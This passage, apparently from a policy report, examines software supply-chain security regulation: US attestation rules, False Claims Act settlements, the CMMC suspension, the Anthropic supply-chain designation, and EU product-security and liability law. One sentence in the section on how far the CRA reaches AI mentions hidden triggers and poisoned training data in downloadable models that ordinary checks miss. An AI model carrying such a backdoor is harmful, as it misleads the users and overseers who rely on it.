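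The supplier with 200 customers, described earlier, would lose 290,000 a year by buying a control worth far more to the whole group than its price. Suppose the government buys only from suppliers with the control. If federal sales bring this supplier a profit of 500,000 a year, it installs the control, and its private customers benefit without paying. If federal sales bring in only 100,000, it gives them up instead. A purchasing rule can therefore drive firms that sell little to the government out of the federal market. The rule also fails if a supplier can claim to have the control without installing it. The government has run into both problems since 2021.

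### SolarWinds and the attestation form

By September 2019, hackers had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. The US government later linked them to Russian intelligence. They slipped malicious code into Orion while SolarWinds was building it, so the company signed the altered updates and sent them to customers in spring 2020. The attack came to light that December. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an altered update. According to the White House, the attackers went on to break into only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The attack led to a securities case over what SolarWinds had told investors and changed how the government buys software.

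CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo* traces the new purchasing policy to Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021 in response to SolarWinds and other attacks. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to describe secure ways of developing software, and required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to make agencies follow that guidance.

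*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), OMB memorandum M-22-18, then required agencies to use software only from producers who could attest that they followed the specified practices. The memorandum bound only the agencies, so it affected suppliers only if they wanted to sell to them. A parallel proposal to add attestation to the standard rules for federal contracts has been open since 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

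The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a common form for the purpose. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the signature of the supplier's chief executive, or of an employee with authority to bind the company. That person declared that, to the best of their knowledge, the company consistently did the following:

- It kept its environments for developing and building software separate and protected, with multi-factor login and regular audits of access.
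- It encrypted sensitive data such as credentials, as far as practicable.
- It monitored its systems continuously and responded to suspected incidents.
- It made a good-faith effort to check the security of its own code and of components from others.
- It kept records of where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checked for vulnerabilities before every release and ran a programme through which outsiders could report flaws.

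The signed statement also covered future versions of the software, and the company had to notify agencies if it stopped following any of the practices. Making a wilfully false statement could be a crime.

The list addresses some of the weaknesses behind recent attacks on AI suppliers. A company with a release pipeline like LiteLLM's before March 2026, in which every step shared one environment, could hardly have signed the form honestly. But the form did not apply to open-source software that an agency obtained for free, which would have exempted LiteLLM's public library. For third-party components inside a paid product, the seller had to vouch for how it managed them, but not for how their authors had built them.

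Young's memorandum let agencies request more than a signed attestation, including an SBOM, the results of automated code checks, or evidence that the supplier accepted outside reports of flaws. For critical software, they could require an outside assessment. A supplier that could not attest to every practice could still sell if it listed the gaps, explained how it limited the risk and submitted a plan to close them. Under the later rules, the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension or a waiver.

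In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stricter system. Suppliers would have submitted technical evidence with their attestations, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*, and CISA would have checked centrally that the attestations were complete. President Trump cancelled these plans in June 2025, which left agencies relying mainly on suppliers' own attestations.

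The requirement was also slow to take effect. Young gave agencies 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and a year for everything else, so the first deadline was 11 June 2023. Two days before that, OMB's *M-23-16 Update to M-22-18 Enhancing Software Security* postponed both deadlines to three and six months after the common form received official approval. According to CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024), CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024, so the new deadlines fell around June and September of that year. The full requirement had been in effect for about 16 months when OMB withdrew the mandate on 23 January 2026.

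### Why OMB withdrew the mandate

OMB ended the attestation requirement in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought, OMB's new director, called the attestation process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not account for the threat from insecure hardware.

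Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set their own policies for checking that both are secure. They may keep using CISA's form, and they may write contracts that require a supplier to provide an up-to-date SBOM on request. Vought told agencies that use such a term for a cloud service to ask for a list of what runs in the live system. Inside Government Contracts explains that a list from a test environment would not be enough.

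Defenders of the uniform rule mostly argue that it imposed little burden and that its replacement may impose more. Nicholas Leiserson, a cyber policy official under Biden, pointed to the government's estimate that the required form took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete. Allan Friedman, a former CISA adviser, wrote that the rule helped agencies without the resources to design their own and spared suppliers from complying with dozens of different ones. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) describes the form as one of the few standard cybersecurity requirements for contractors across all federal agencies. If a supplier sells to 24 agencies and each adopts its own form of similar length, completing them all would take 80 hours.

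Ari Schwartz, of the law firm Venable, told Cybersecurity Dive that some agencies sent suppliers further questions even after receiving the common form, and that the work was substantial for companies with many products. Some agencies also asked companies to attest to products long past the end of support, which the companies could not do because the products had flaws. These complaints are about how agencies ran the process, and a central office could have fixed most of the problems without ending the mandate.

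The 3-hour estimate also leaves out the cost of following the practices and of checking that the signed statement is true. James Lewis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, said that suppliers' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security "was the real burden". If so, that fear also gave the form its force, because a supplier that did not follow the practices had to improve, admit the gap or take a legal risk. A supplier that already followed them had little to fear from signing. The vaguer items weakened this pressure, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had not made a "good-faith effort".

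No published study appears to have measured whether attestation changed how suppliers develop software. Counting signed forms would not measure this, because a supplier that already followed the practices could sign without changing anything. Vought offered no data for the claim that the process diverted money from security, nor did its defenders offer any to show that it had improved security.

Researchers could have tested the mandate better by comparing how fast suppliers fixed flaws in covered and exempt products, since software developed before 14 September 2022 was exempt until its next major version. Even this comparison would have missed improvements that a company made to all its products at once. Schwartz judged it "too early to say" whether the withdrawal would affect the security of the software that agencies use, and it is equally uncertain whether the mandate itself affected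 it.

### How a false statement about security becomes expensive

A supplier can still face a large penalty if it breaks a promise about security in a federal contract. The main instrument is the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War that Congress passed to deal with fraudulent contractors. It works as follows:

1. A contract requires the supplier to meet stated security standards.
2. The supplier knows that it does not meet them, or recklessly avoids finding out, but sends the government an invoice anyway.
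3. The invoice implies that the supplier has done what the contract requires. If the failure was important enough to affect the government's decision to pay, the invoice is a false claim.
4. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.
5. An insider can start the case on the government's behalf. If the government takes it over, the insider usually receives between 15% and 25% of the money recovered.

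Tripling the damages compensates for undiscovered cases. A contractor with a one-in-three chance of getting caught would profit on average from cheating if it had to repay only what it gained. With triple damages it would break even on average, and the separate penalties would make it lose money. Most cases end in a settlement, however, which can be for much less than the maximum.

Paying insiders also addresses the information asymmetry described earlier, because employees can see what customers cannot. The November 2026 settlement with the aerospace contractor ILC Dover and the related company ILC Astrospace began with a complaint from Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The government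 alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they charged for work while knowing they had not met the contracts' security requirements. They allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and failed to write and update the required security plans.

Root will receive $2.35 million, or 18% of the settlement. Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026), a press release from Root's lawyers, presents the settlement as a record for this kind of case. Starks calls it one of the bigger ones since the Justice Department began using the law against poor cybersecurity in 2022.

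ILC Dover's parent company, Ingersoll Rand, did not admit liability. It said it discovered the problem after buying the firm in June 2024 and fixed it by October. If so, the new owner took about four months to correct failures that had allegedly lasted six years. The obstacle was probably a lack of urgency, as with LiteLLM, which repaired its release pipeline in one week.

Honeywell Aerospace settled a smaller case on 1 September for $2,042,518. According to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026), a Honeywell business unit submitted claims from April 2020 to December 2023 that were false because one of its networks did not meet NIST Special Publication 800-171, the standard covering sensitive government information on contractors' own systems. The whistleblower, former employee Rachel Tenney, will receive $375,823, again about 18%.

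Whether payments of this size would persuade a company to comply depends on how much it saves by cheating, which can't be determined from either settlement. For example, if a control costs $300,000 a year, skipping it for six years would save $1.8 million. A $13 million settlement would make that unprofitable if the chance of having to pay exceeded 14%. Honeywell's alleged violation lasted three and three-quarter years, which would save about $1.1 million at the same yearly cost, so the chance of a $2 million settlement would have to exceed 55%. Settlements as small as Honeywell's therefore deter only companies that expect to be caught or that would lose much more in future contracts.

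The government does not have to show that anyone stole data, so a whistleblower can report a missing safeguard before an attacker finds it. This is a major advantage over the pressures that followed the incidents of 2026, nearly all of which started only after an attack.

The law also reaches some distance along a supply chain:

- Swiss Automation made parts for the Pentagon's main contractors. It agreed to pay over poor protection of drawings of those parts, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*, which describes the company as having caused others to submit false claims.
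- Illumina, a biotechnology company, paid $9.8 million in a case about insecure software in products it sold to federal agencies, which National Law Review's *DOJ False Claims Act Priorities* (2025) covers.
- Aero Turbine and its private-equity owner paid $1.75 million between them. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* gives both credit for cooperating after the violations came to light through voluntary disclosure.

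None of these cases relied on CISA's form, so the end of the attestation mandate did not end this kind of enforcement. Leiserson argued that the form had made it easier to bring a claim against a supplier, because a signed statement establishes what the supplier promised. Without the form, a case depends on what each agency writes into its contract. We also cannot tell from the settlements how many contractors improved their security because they feared one.

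### Self-assessment and outside assessors at the Pentagon

Companies that assess their own compliance can report the wrong score, as MORSECORP, a contractor to the Army and the Air Force, did. The Pentagon scores compliance with the NIST standard on a scale from −203 to 110. In 2021 MORSECORP reported a score of 104. Its consultant said in 2022 that the true score was −142, but the company did not correct its report until 2023, after it received a government subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

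The Pentagon designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to catch such errors before it awards a contract. The programme, established in 2019, has three levels based on the sensitivity of the information a contractor handles. In Phase I, contractors mostly assess themselves. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required contractors that handle controlled unclassified information to be assessed by accredited outside firms (McGuireWoods, *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review*, 2026).

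On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II. Officials also told contracting staff to remove the requirements for outside assessment from new solicitations and existing contracts, according to Byte Back (2026). Contractors must still assess themselves and protect sensitive information. In its official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War promises enforcement through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments".

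The Pentagon's official reason for suspending CMMC phase 2 was the cost to smaller firms. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, adds that there were too few assessors.

The cost of a security assessment might reasonably lead some firms to stop selling to the Pentagon, such as a specialist that supplies a few parts or an AI start-up with one pilot contract. When the Pentagon issued the programme's main rule in 2024, it estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company nearly $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. It expected about 77,000 companies to need an outside assessment. At roughly $35,000 a year,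 the assessment would use up all the profit on $350,000 of annual defence sales for a firm with a 10% margin.

These estimates exclude the cost of the safeguards because many contractors already had a contractual duty to install them. The announcement cites Small Business Administration data that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of the defence industry, but it does not give the number of firms that left, their reasons for leaving, or the number of contractors that comply. Those reasons matter for judging the suspension. If the firms already met the standard but could not afford the assessment, outside assessment was too expensive. If they had never met the standard and left when someone was about to check, the programme was exposing a problem that self-assessment had hidden.

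A Pentagon task force had 60 days, until mid-September, to recommend changes. By late October it had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The suspension may also face a legal challenge. In *Rulemaking by Memo*, Rishikof and McLaughlin (2026) argue that the courts may not accept officials' use of a memo to suspend the programme.

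Companies that paid early for an outside assessment now compete with rivals that saved the money. OMB's withdrawal of the attestation mandate six months earlier had a similar effect on suppliers that had prepared for it. If suppliers learn to expect reversals, waiting will seem sensible, and the next requirement will be weaker from the day it is announced.

### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

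A buyer's strongest sanction is to exclude a supplier. The US government can designate a company as a supply-chain risk and keep its products out of government work on security grounds. In 2026 the Pentagon used this power against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

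The dispute produced two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

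The government's argument has some force. A military that relies on an AI model needs to know that the supplier will not change or disable it during an operation, and a supplier that objects to certain uses might have a motive to do so. But most suppliers of hosted software can alter their products remotely. If the Pentagon would accept that control from a supplier that agreed to all its terms, then the argument rests mainly on the disagreement over terms. The government could have addressed much of the risk by less drastic means, such as running a fixed copy of the model on its own systems or buying from another supplier.

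Security also requires that suppliers be able to influence their products, so that they can repair flaws quickly, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that behaves dangerously. The attestation form treated continuous monitoring and timely repair as signs of a responsible supplier. A developer that did not want to end up in Anthropic's position might give up some of this control or avoid stating publicly what its models should not do.

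When the government uses a security power in a dispute over terms, it also weakens suppliers' incentive to be secure. In the example at the start of this section, the supplier installs the control to keep its federal sales. If it can lose those sales over its terms of use, however secure its product is, the control protects less of its income and is less worth buying. Other customers also learn less from a designation, because it might mean that the product is dangerous or only that its maker disagreed with the government. The government could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the specific weakness it found and how the supplier could remove it.

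### What federal terms ask of AI suppliers

The government's general software security rules contain almost nothing specific to AI. Neither Vought's memorandum nor CISA's form mentions model weights or training data. While the attestation mandate was in force, a company selling access to a hosted model would normally have had to sign the form, because the rules covered cloud services and software that changes continuously. Each agency now decides whether to require the form. An AI company that handles sensitive defence information must still meet the NIST standard, and it risks a False Claims Act case if it bills the Pentagon knowing that it does not.

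OMB has separate rules for buying AI, but they deal mainly with matters other than security. In Memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025), OMB told agencies to include contract terms that stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In Memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025), it told them to require that language models meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to obtain documents such as a model card, which describes a model and its limits.

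An agency that wants more can use guidance NIST published in 2024 for developers of generative AI. The guidance extends the general framework behind the attestation form to AI and includes practices for protecting model weights and checking training data before use. It is voluntary unless an agency puts it in a contract.

Free components remain the hardest for federal purchasing rules to reach. The developer of a model that anyone can download for free does not sell it to the government, so it has no federal sales to lose and makes no claim for payment that could be false. When a paid product contains such a model, the rules put pressure on the product's seller instead. CISA asks the seller, in its form, to keep records of where its components came from, but not to hand them over. An agency that wanted to know which model a product like Cursor's Composer 2 is built on would have to ask in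 its own contract.

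## European product-security and liability law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) makes security a legal condition for selling almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network. A supplier can avoid the American government's security terms by giving up federal sales, but to avoid the CRA it would have to give up commercial sales across the EU. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027, so its effect on security can still mostly only be predicted. The EU has also revised its rules on who pays when a product causes harm, and other European laws require customers to check their suppliers.

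### A condition for selling in the EU

The CRA follows the model of EU product-safety law. As *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* explains, legislators set essential requirements, European standards bodies work out the technical details, and manufacturers must show that their products comply. Compliant products carry the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. National authorities will be able to pull non-compliant products from the market, as Stanislavova reports in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

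The supplier with 200 customers would lose 290,000 a year by buying its control voluntarily. If the CRA makes the control compulsory, the supplier will buy it as long as its EU profits exceed that amount. Its competitors must buy it too, so it can add 1,450 to each customer's yearly bill without a careless rival undercutting it. Manufacturers also seem to expect to pass on their costs. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, a Linux Foundation survey (Lawson, 2026), found that 40% of 194 manufacturers planned to raise prices because of the Act. Those that had settled on a figure expected an average rise of 4%.

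A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, even if the product is free (Springlex, 2024). A company that assembles bought-in components and sells the result under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of official guidance. Cursor would therefore be responsible for its coding tool even though Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model.

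On 27 July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on implementing the Cyber Resilience Act, with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the Commission interprets the Act.

Under the CRA, manufacturers must check the third-party components they use. They do not have to ensure that each free component satisfies the CRA by itself, but the finished product must, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, points out that cost and internal risk tolerance are not enough to justify leaving a risk in place. In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm stops spending on security when another dollar saves it less than a dollar. The CRA replaces that calculation with a standard that takes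 users' losses into account.

What counts as an adequate check is less clear. At a workshop described by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), participants asked what a manufacturer should do if it uses a component with only one maintainer, or an old version of a well-maintained component.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell its maintainer and share any fix. *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, notes that this duty starts only in December 2027. The duty directly addresses the externality, because an upstream fix protects every user of the component. The manufacturer is excused if the maintainer already knows about the flaw or if the component no longer has a maintainer, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

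OpenSSF reports that some manufacturers currently keep fixes to themselves because they don't want to reveal which components they use. Keeping fixes private takes a lot of work, however. Lawson cites earlier research in which the average organisation spent about 5,160 working hours per release cycle maintaining 86 private copies of open-source components.

A manufacturer that breaches the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with turnover above €600 million. The fine for misleading the authorities is up to €5 million or 1% of turnover. A sales ban would be worse than a fine for many companies, such as one that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and so has much more than 2.5% of turnover to lose.

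### Open-source stewards

The Act is more lenient toward open-source projects. Software supplied free of charge is generally not "placed on the market" unless its supplier uses it to make money from other products or requires personal data for unrelated purposes. Orrick explains that asking for donations does not normally change this, and that people who contribute code without controlling releases are not responsible for the product.

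"Stewards" are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy and report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but Lawson notes that they are exempt from fines for any breach. Their duties also begin in December 2027.

A company that sells one version of an open-source program and gives away another is the manufacturer of the paid version and, under the guidance, a steward of the free one. LiteLLM appears to be such a company. In October 2026, seven months after the compromise that reached Mercor, it suffered a second one that affected only the free public version. Even if the CRA had fully applied, the company might have faced no fine, as that version's steward. The authorities could argue that LiteLLM uses the free version to attract paying customers and is therefore the manufacturer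 of both.

The legal basis for this double role is also weak. Fermigier (2026) points out in *Cyber Resilience Act* that the English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to exclude any company that sells software. The French text seems to exclude only the manufacturer of the same product. All language versions have equal force, and neither of these two permits as much as the guidance does. The Commission can also revise the guidance.

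### Reporting since September 2026

The first duty for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. They must report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as the introduction of malicious code. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the timetable:

| Stage | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
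|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The 24-hour period starts when an initial assessment makes the manufacturer reasonably certain that a reportable event has occurred. A newly published flaw in a component isn't enough to start it. According to SCHUTZWERK, the manufacturer must check whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code in the product, and whether anyone is exploiting it there. The reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

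Manufacturers file their reports on a website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The site sends each report to the agency and to a national incident-response team, as ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes. Fermigier notes that the site offered no automated connection at launch, so manufacturers had to type each report into about twenty fields. Manufacturers must also warn affected users, but the reports usually stay confidential, according to Werry and colleagues, so other customers can't use them to compare suppliers.

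No official count of reports appears to be public yet, and one would be hard to interpret because a rise could reflect more attacks or better detection. *Cyber Resilience Act* (heise online, 2026) reported on 1 December that the German government's first review found the reporting process was working, but that more work was needed on testing bodies and capacity.

### Preparing for December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of new products will have to:

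- release them without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings;
- protect the data that the products store and transmit;
- keep track of the software components inside them;
- repair flaws without delay and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years;
- document how each product complies, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.

Stanislavova explains that most manufacturers can assess their own products, but that an independent body will have to check some higher-risk ones, such as firewalls and smart cards.

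The Act is less explicit about the systems a manufacturer uses to build and publish its software, which is where attackers got into SolarWinds and LiteLLM. Orrick reports that the guidance excludes build pipelines and the infrastructure that distributes security updates from the product, but SCHUTZWERK reads it as including an update service the manufacturer runs. A regulator could also rely on the general requirement, reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, that products be "designed, developed and produced" to be appropriately secure. A company that lets every tool in its pipeline read its publishing credentials would struggle to show that it meets this requirement.

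Many companies do not seem ready for the CRA. In early 2026, Lawson surveyed 843 people recruited from the Linux Foundation's subscribers, its partner communities and social media. Of these, 66% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the CRA, compared with 62% of 685 people surveyed a year earlier. The difference could be due to chance or to the later survey reaching new audiences, so awareness may not have changed.

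The sample was not random. People who follow the Linux Foundation probably know more about software regulation than most developers, which suggests that awareness is even lower elsewhere. But some respondents work for organisations that the Act does not cover and have little reason to know about it. More worryingly, only 41% of the manufacturers surveyed expected to comply fully by December 2027, and another 39% did not know when they would.

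Only 32% of the manufacturers produced an SBOM for every product, about the same as the year before. According to Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries*, 78% of respondents to a survey that ENISA conducted in late 2025 had begun to implement SBOMs, but 44% were still in a pilot or limited deployment. If the 44% are part of the 78%, only 34% had gone further, which is close to Lawson's 32%. ENISA credits the CRA with speeding up adoption. This is plausible, but American agencies and private customers were asking for SBOMs in the same years, so the survey cannot isolate the Act's effect.

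Manufacturers are also still waiting for technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies agreed to write about 41 of these standards. By November 2026, two foundational standards had passed their final votes, but the one on secure development and vulnerability handling was still a draft, and the Official Journal had cited none, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today* (2026). CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards* describes another 17 drafts, each for a particular kind of product, that were open for public comment that autumn.

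This delay may cause a queue for independent testing. Makers can assess some important products themselves only if they apply a harmonised standard. Without one, they need an independent testing body, and Addleshaw Goddard advises booking early because capacity is limited.

### Objections from industry and open-source developers

Much of the lobbying over the CRA has concerned cloud services. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that cloud services should fall under the Act only when they form part of a product. The final guidance largely matches this position. It counts a remote service as part of a product if the service processes data at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer developed it or had it developed.

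The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that some cloud services may face overlapping duties under the CRA and NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of essential services. It also objects that an organisation giving only incidental help to an open-source project might become a steward, and that the rules for reusing documents across similar products are unclear. On the last point, Orrick notes that the guidance permits reuse if the differences between the products do not affect their security.

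When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, open-source developers feared that it would make volunteers responsible for software they gave away. In Fermigier's view, the final text and the guidance protect individual contributors and projects that make no money. It is still unclear who will pay maintainers for the extra work.

Small firms have a stronger complaint because they spread the cost of compliance over fewer sales. According to Lawson, 47% of small and medium-sized manufacturers expected to raise prices, and 11% expected rises of more than 15%. The Act exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still make their products secure. An exemption from that duty would be hard to defend, since a small supplier can expose thousands of customers.

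### How far the CRA reaches AI

Whether the CRA applies to an AI model depends on how people obtain it. The Commission may later publish guidance on how the CRA fits with the EU's AI Act, but for now companies have to apply the general tests.

It is unclear whether the weights of a model that anyone can download count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as computer code, and the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) describes two forms, machine code and source code. Model weights are long lists of numbers and don't clearly fit either description. However, developers usually publish weights together with code for running them, and that package looks more like software.

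A developer that shares such a package under an open-source licence and makes no money from it would escape a manufacturer's duties. Some models described as "open" restrict how they can be used, which may disqualify them, because the Act defines open-source software as software that people may freely use, modify and redistribute. A developer that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid service may also count as commercial. Any company that builds the model into a product must check it as a component, but ordinary checks don't reliably find hidden triggers or poisoned training data.

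The rules are clearer for an AI feature inside an installed product. Cursor's coding tool is a program that users install, so it falls under the CRA. Composer 2 would probably count as part of the product, because Cursor trained the final model and the tool's AI functions depend on it. According to SCHUTZWERK, running the model on rented infrastructure does not change this. If a user selects another company's hosted model instead, that model is more likely to count as an outside dependency. Cursor would then have to consider the risk of relying on it, but would not have to bring it up to the CRA's standard. A product maker can therefore reduce its legal duties by buying its AI from another company, even though this gives it less control over security.

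The CRA usually doesn't cover a model that people reach only through a web browser, because they don't install anything. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application normally isn't, unless it supports the functions of a product. This distinction matters less for developers that also distribute apps. OpenAI distributes the Mac apps described earlier, and a ChatGPT app could do little without the hosted models behind it, so those models would probably count as part of the product. Browser access to the same models would not bring them under the Act. A developer that offers only online access to its model, with no app, would remain outside the Act.

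### The revised Product Liability Directive

The CRA punishes manufacturers that break its rules but does not compensate victims. The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers compensation for harm caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

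The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Unlike the CRA, it treats installed and online software alike, so a hosted model is also a product. It excludes open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for defects the software causes in that product, and cannot shift that liability to the volunteers who wrote it.

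Three provisions are especially relevant to security:

- A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a missing security update that it could have supplied.
- An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a flaw in the product made the attack possible.
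- A court must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the CRA could therefore help a victim win.

The Directive gives a right to compensation only to people, not to companies. Relatives can claim after a death, an insurer that has paid a victim can claim in the victim's place, and national law may let a consumer organisation sue on a victim's behalf. Compensation covers losses from death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and from damage to property or data. It does not cover property used only for work or data used for professional purposes.

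These limits exclude most of the losses described in this report. If a malicious package steals a company's credentials, the company pays for the investigation and may lose customers, but nobody suffers harm that the Directive covers. Mercor could not have used the Directive to claim compensation from LiteLLM for the work it lost. The supplier with 200 business customers would still bear almost none of their losses, and the control becomes worth buying only when the supplier bears at least 29% of them.

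The exclusion rests on the idea that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance, while consumers can't. This works between a company and its direct supplier, but not when the weak component comes from a distant supplier with whom the company has no contract, or from a free project whose licence disclaims responsibility. Businesses can still sue under national law, subject to any limits in those laws and their own contracts.

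The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The American debate over software liability

American law also gives businesses few ways to recover losses from insecure software. Licences usually disclaim responsibility, and many state courts apply the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence suits over purely financial harm and leaves those losses to contracts.

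In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines sued over losses that it put at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had argued that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia let Delta proceed with claims that included gross negligence, which can sometimes defeat such a cap. A customer with fewer resources might not have sued.

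In 2002, a US National Academies panel suggested that legislators consider exposing software vendors to more liability for breaches. President Biden's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy revived the idea (Messieh, 2024, *Design questions in the software liability debate*). The strategy proposed a law that would stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract and would protect companies that followed recognised secure practices. It explicitly opposed placing the burden on open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. Congress has not passed such a law.

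Opponents of liability argue that all complex software has flaws, that courts can't easily judge whether a particular flaw was avoidable, and that the cost of insurance would favour large companies. Most supporters want vendors to be liable only when they fall short of a standard of care, meaning a legal description of what a reasonable vendor does, but they disagree about how to write it.

Jim Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* (2024) proposed holding vendors liable for specific, well-known product weaknesses, such as a password built into the code. For subtler flaws, a vendor could earn a safe harbour by showing that it followed a sound development process. The law professors Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky suggested pairing a safe harbour for listed good practices with automatic liability for listed bad ones. Both proposals would spare courts from deciding in every case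 how much security was enough.

A safe harbour can also influence a supplier more strongly than liability for all harm. Take the supplier with 200 customers again:

- If it is liable whether or not it has the control, buying the control halves its expected bill. This is worth the price only if it has to bear at least 29% of its customers' losses.
- If the control earns it a safe harbour, buying the control removes its liability to customers altogether. This is worth the price if it would otherwise have to bear just 14.5% of their losses.

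The threshold is half as high because the supplier avoids the whole bill instead of half of it. The lower threshold helps when many victims never sue. But customers still face an expected loss of 1 million a year after the supplier installs the control, and nobody compensates them. The supplier also has no legal reason to do anything that isn't on the list. If the list had treated valid provenance records as sufficient in 2026, it would have protected a supplier whose release process attackers had taken over.

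Some US states already have a limited version. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they had a security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The defence protects companies that hold personal data but does little to make their software suppliers more careful.

### Duties on customers

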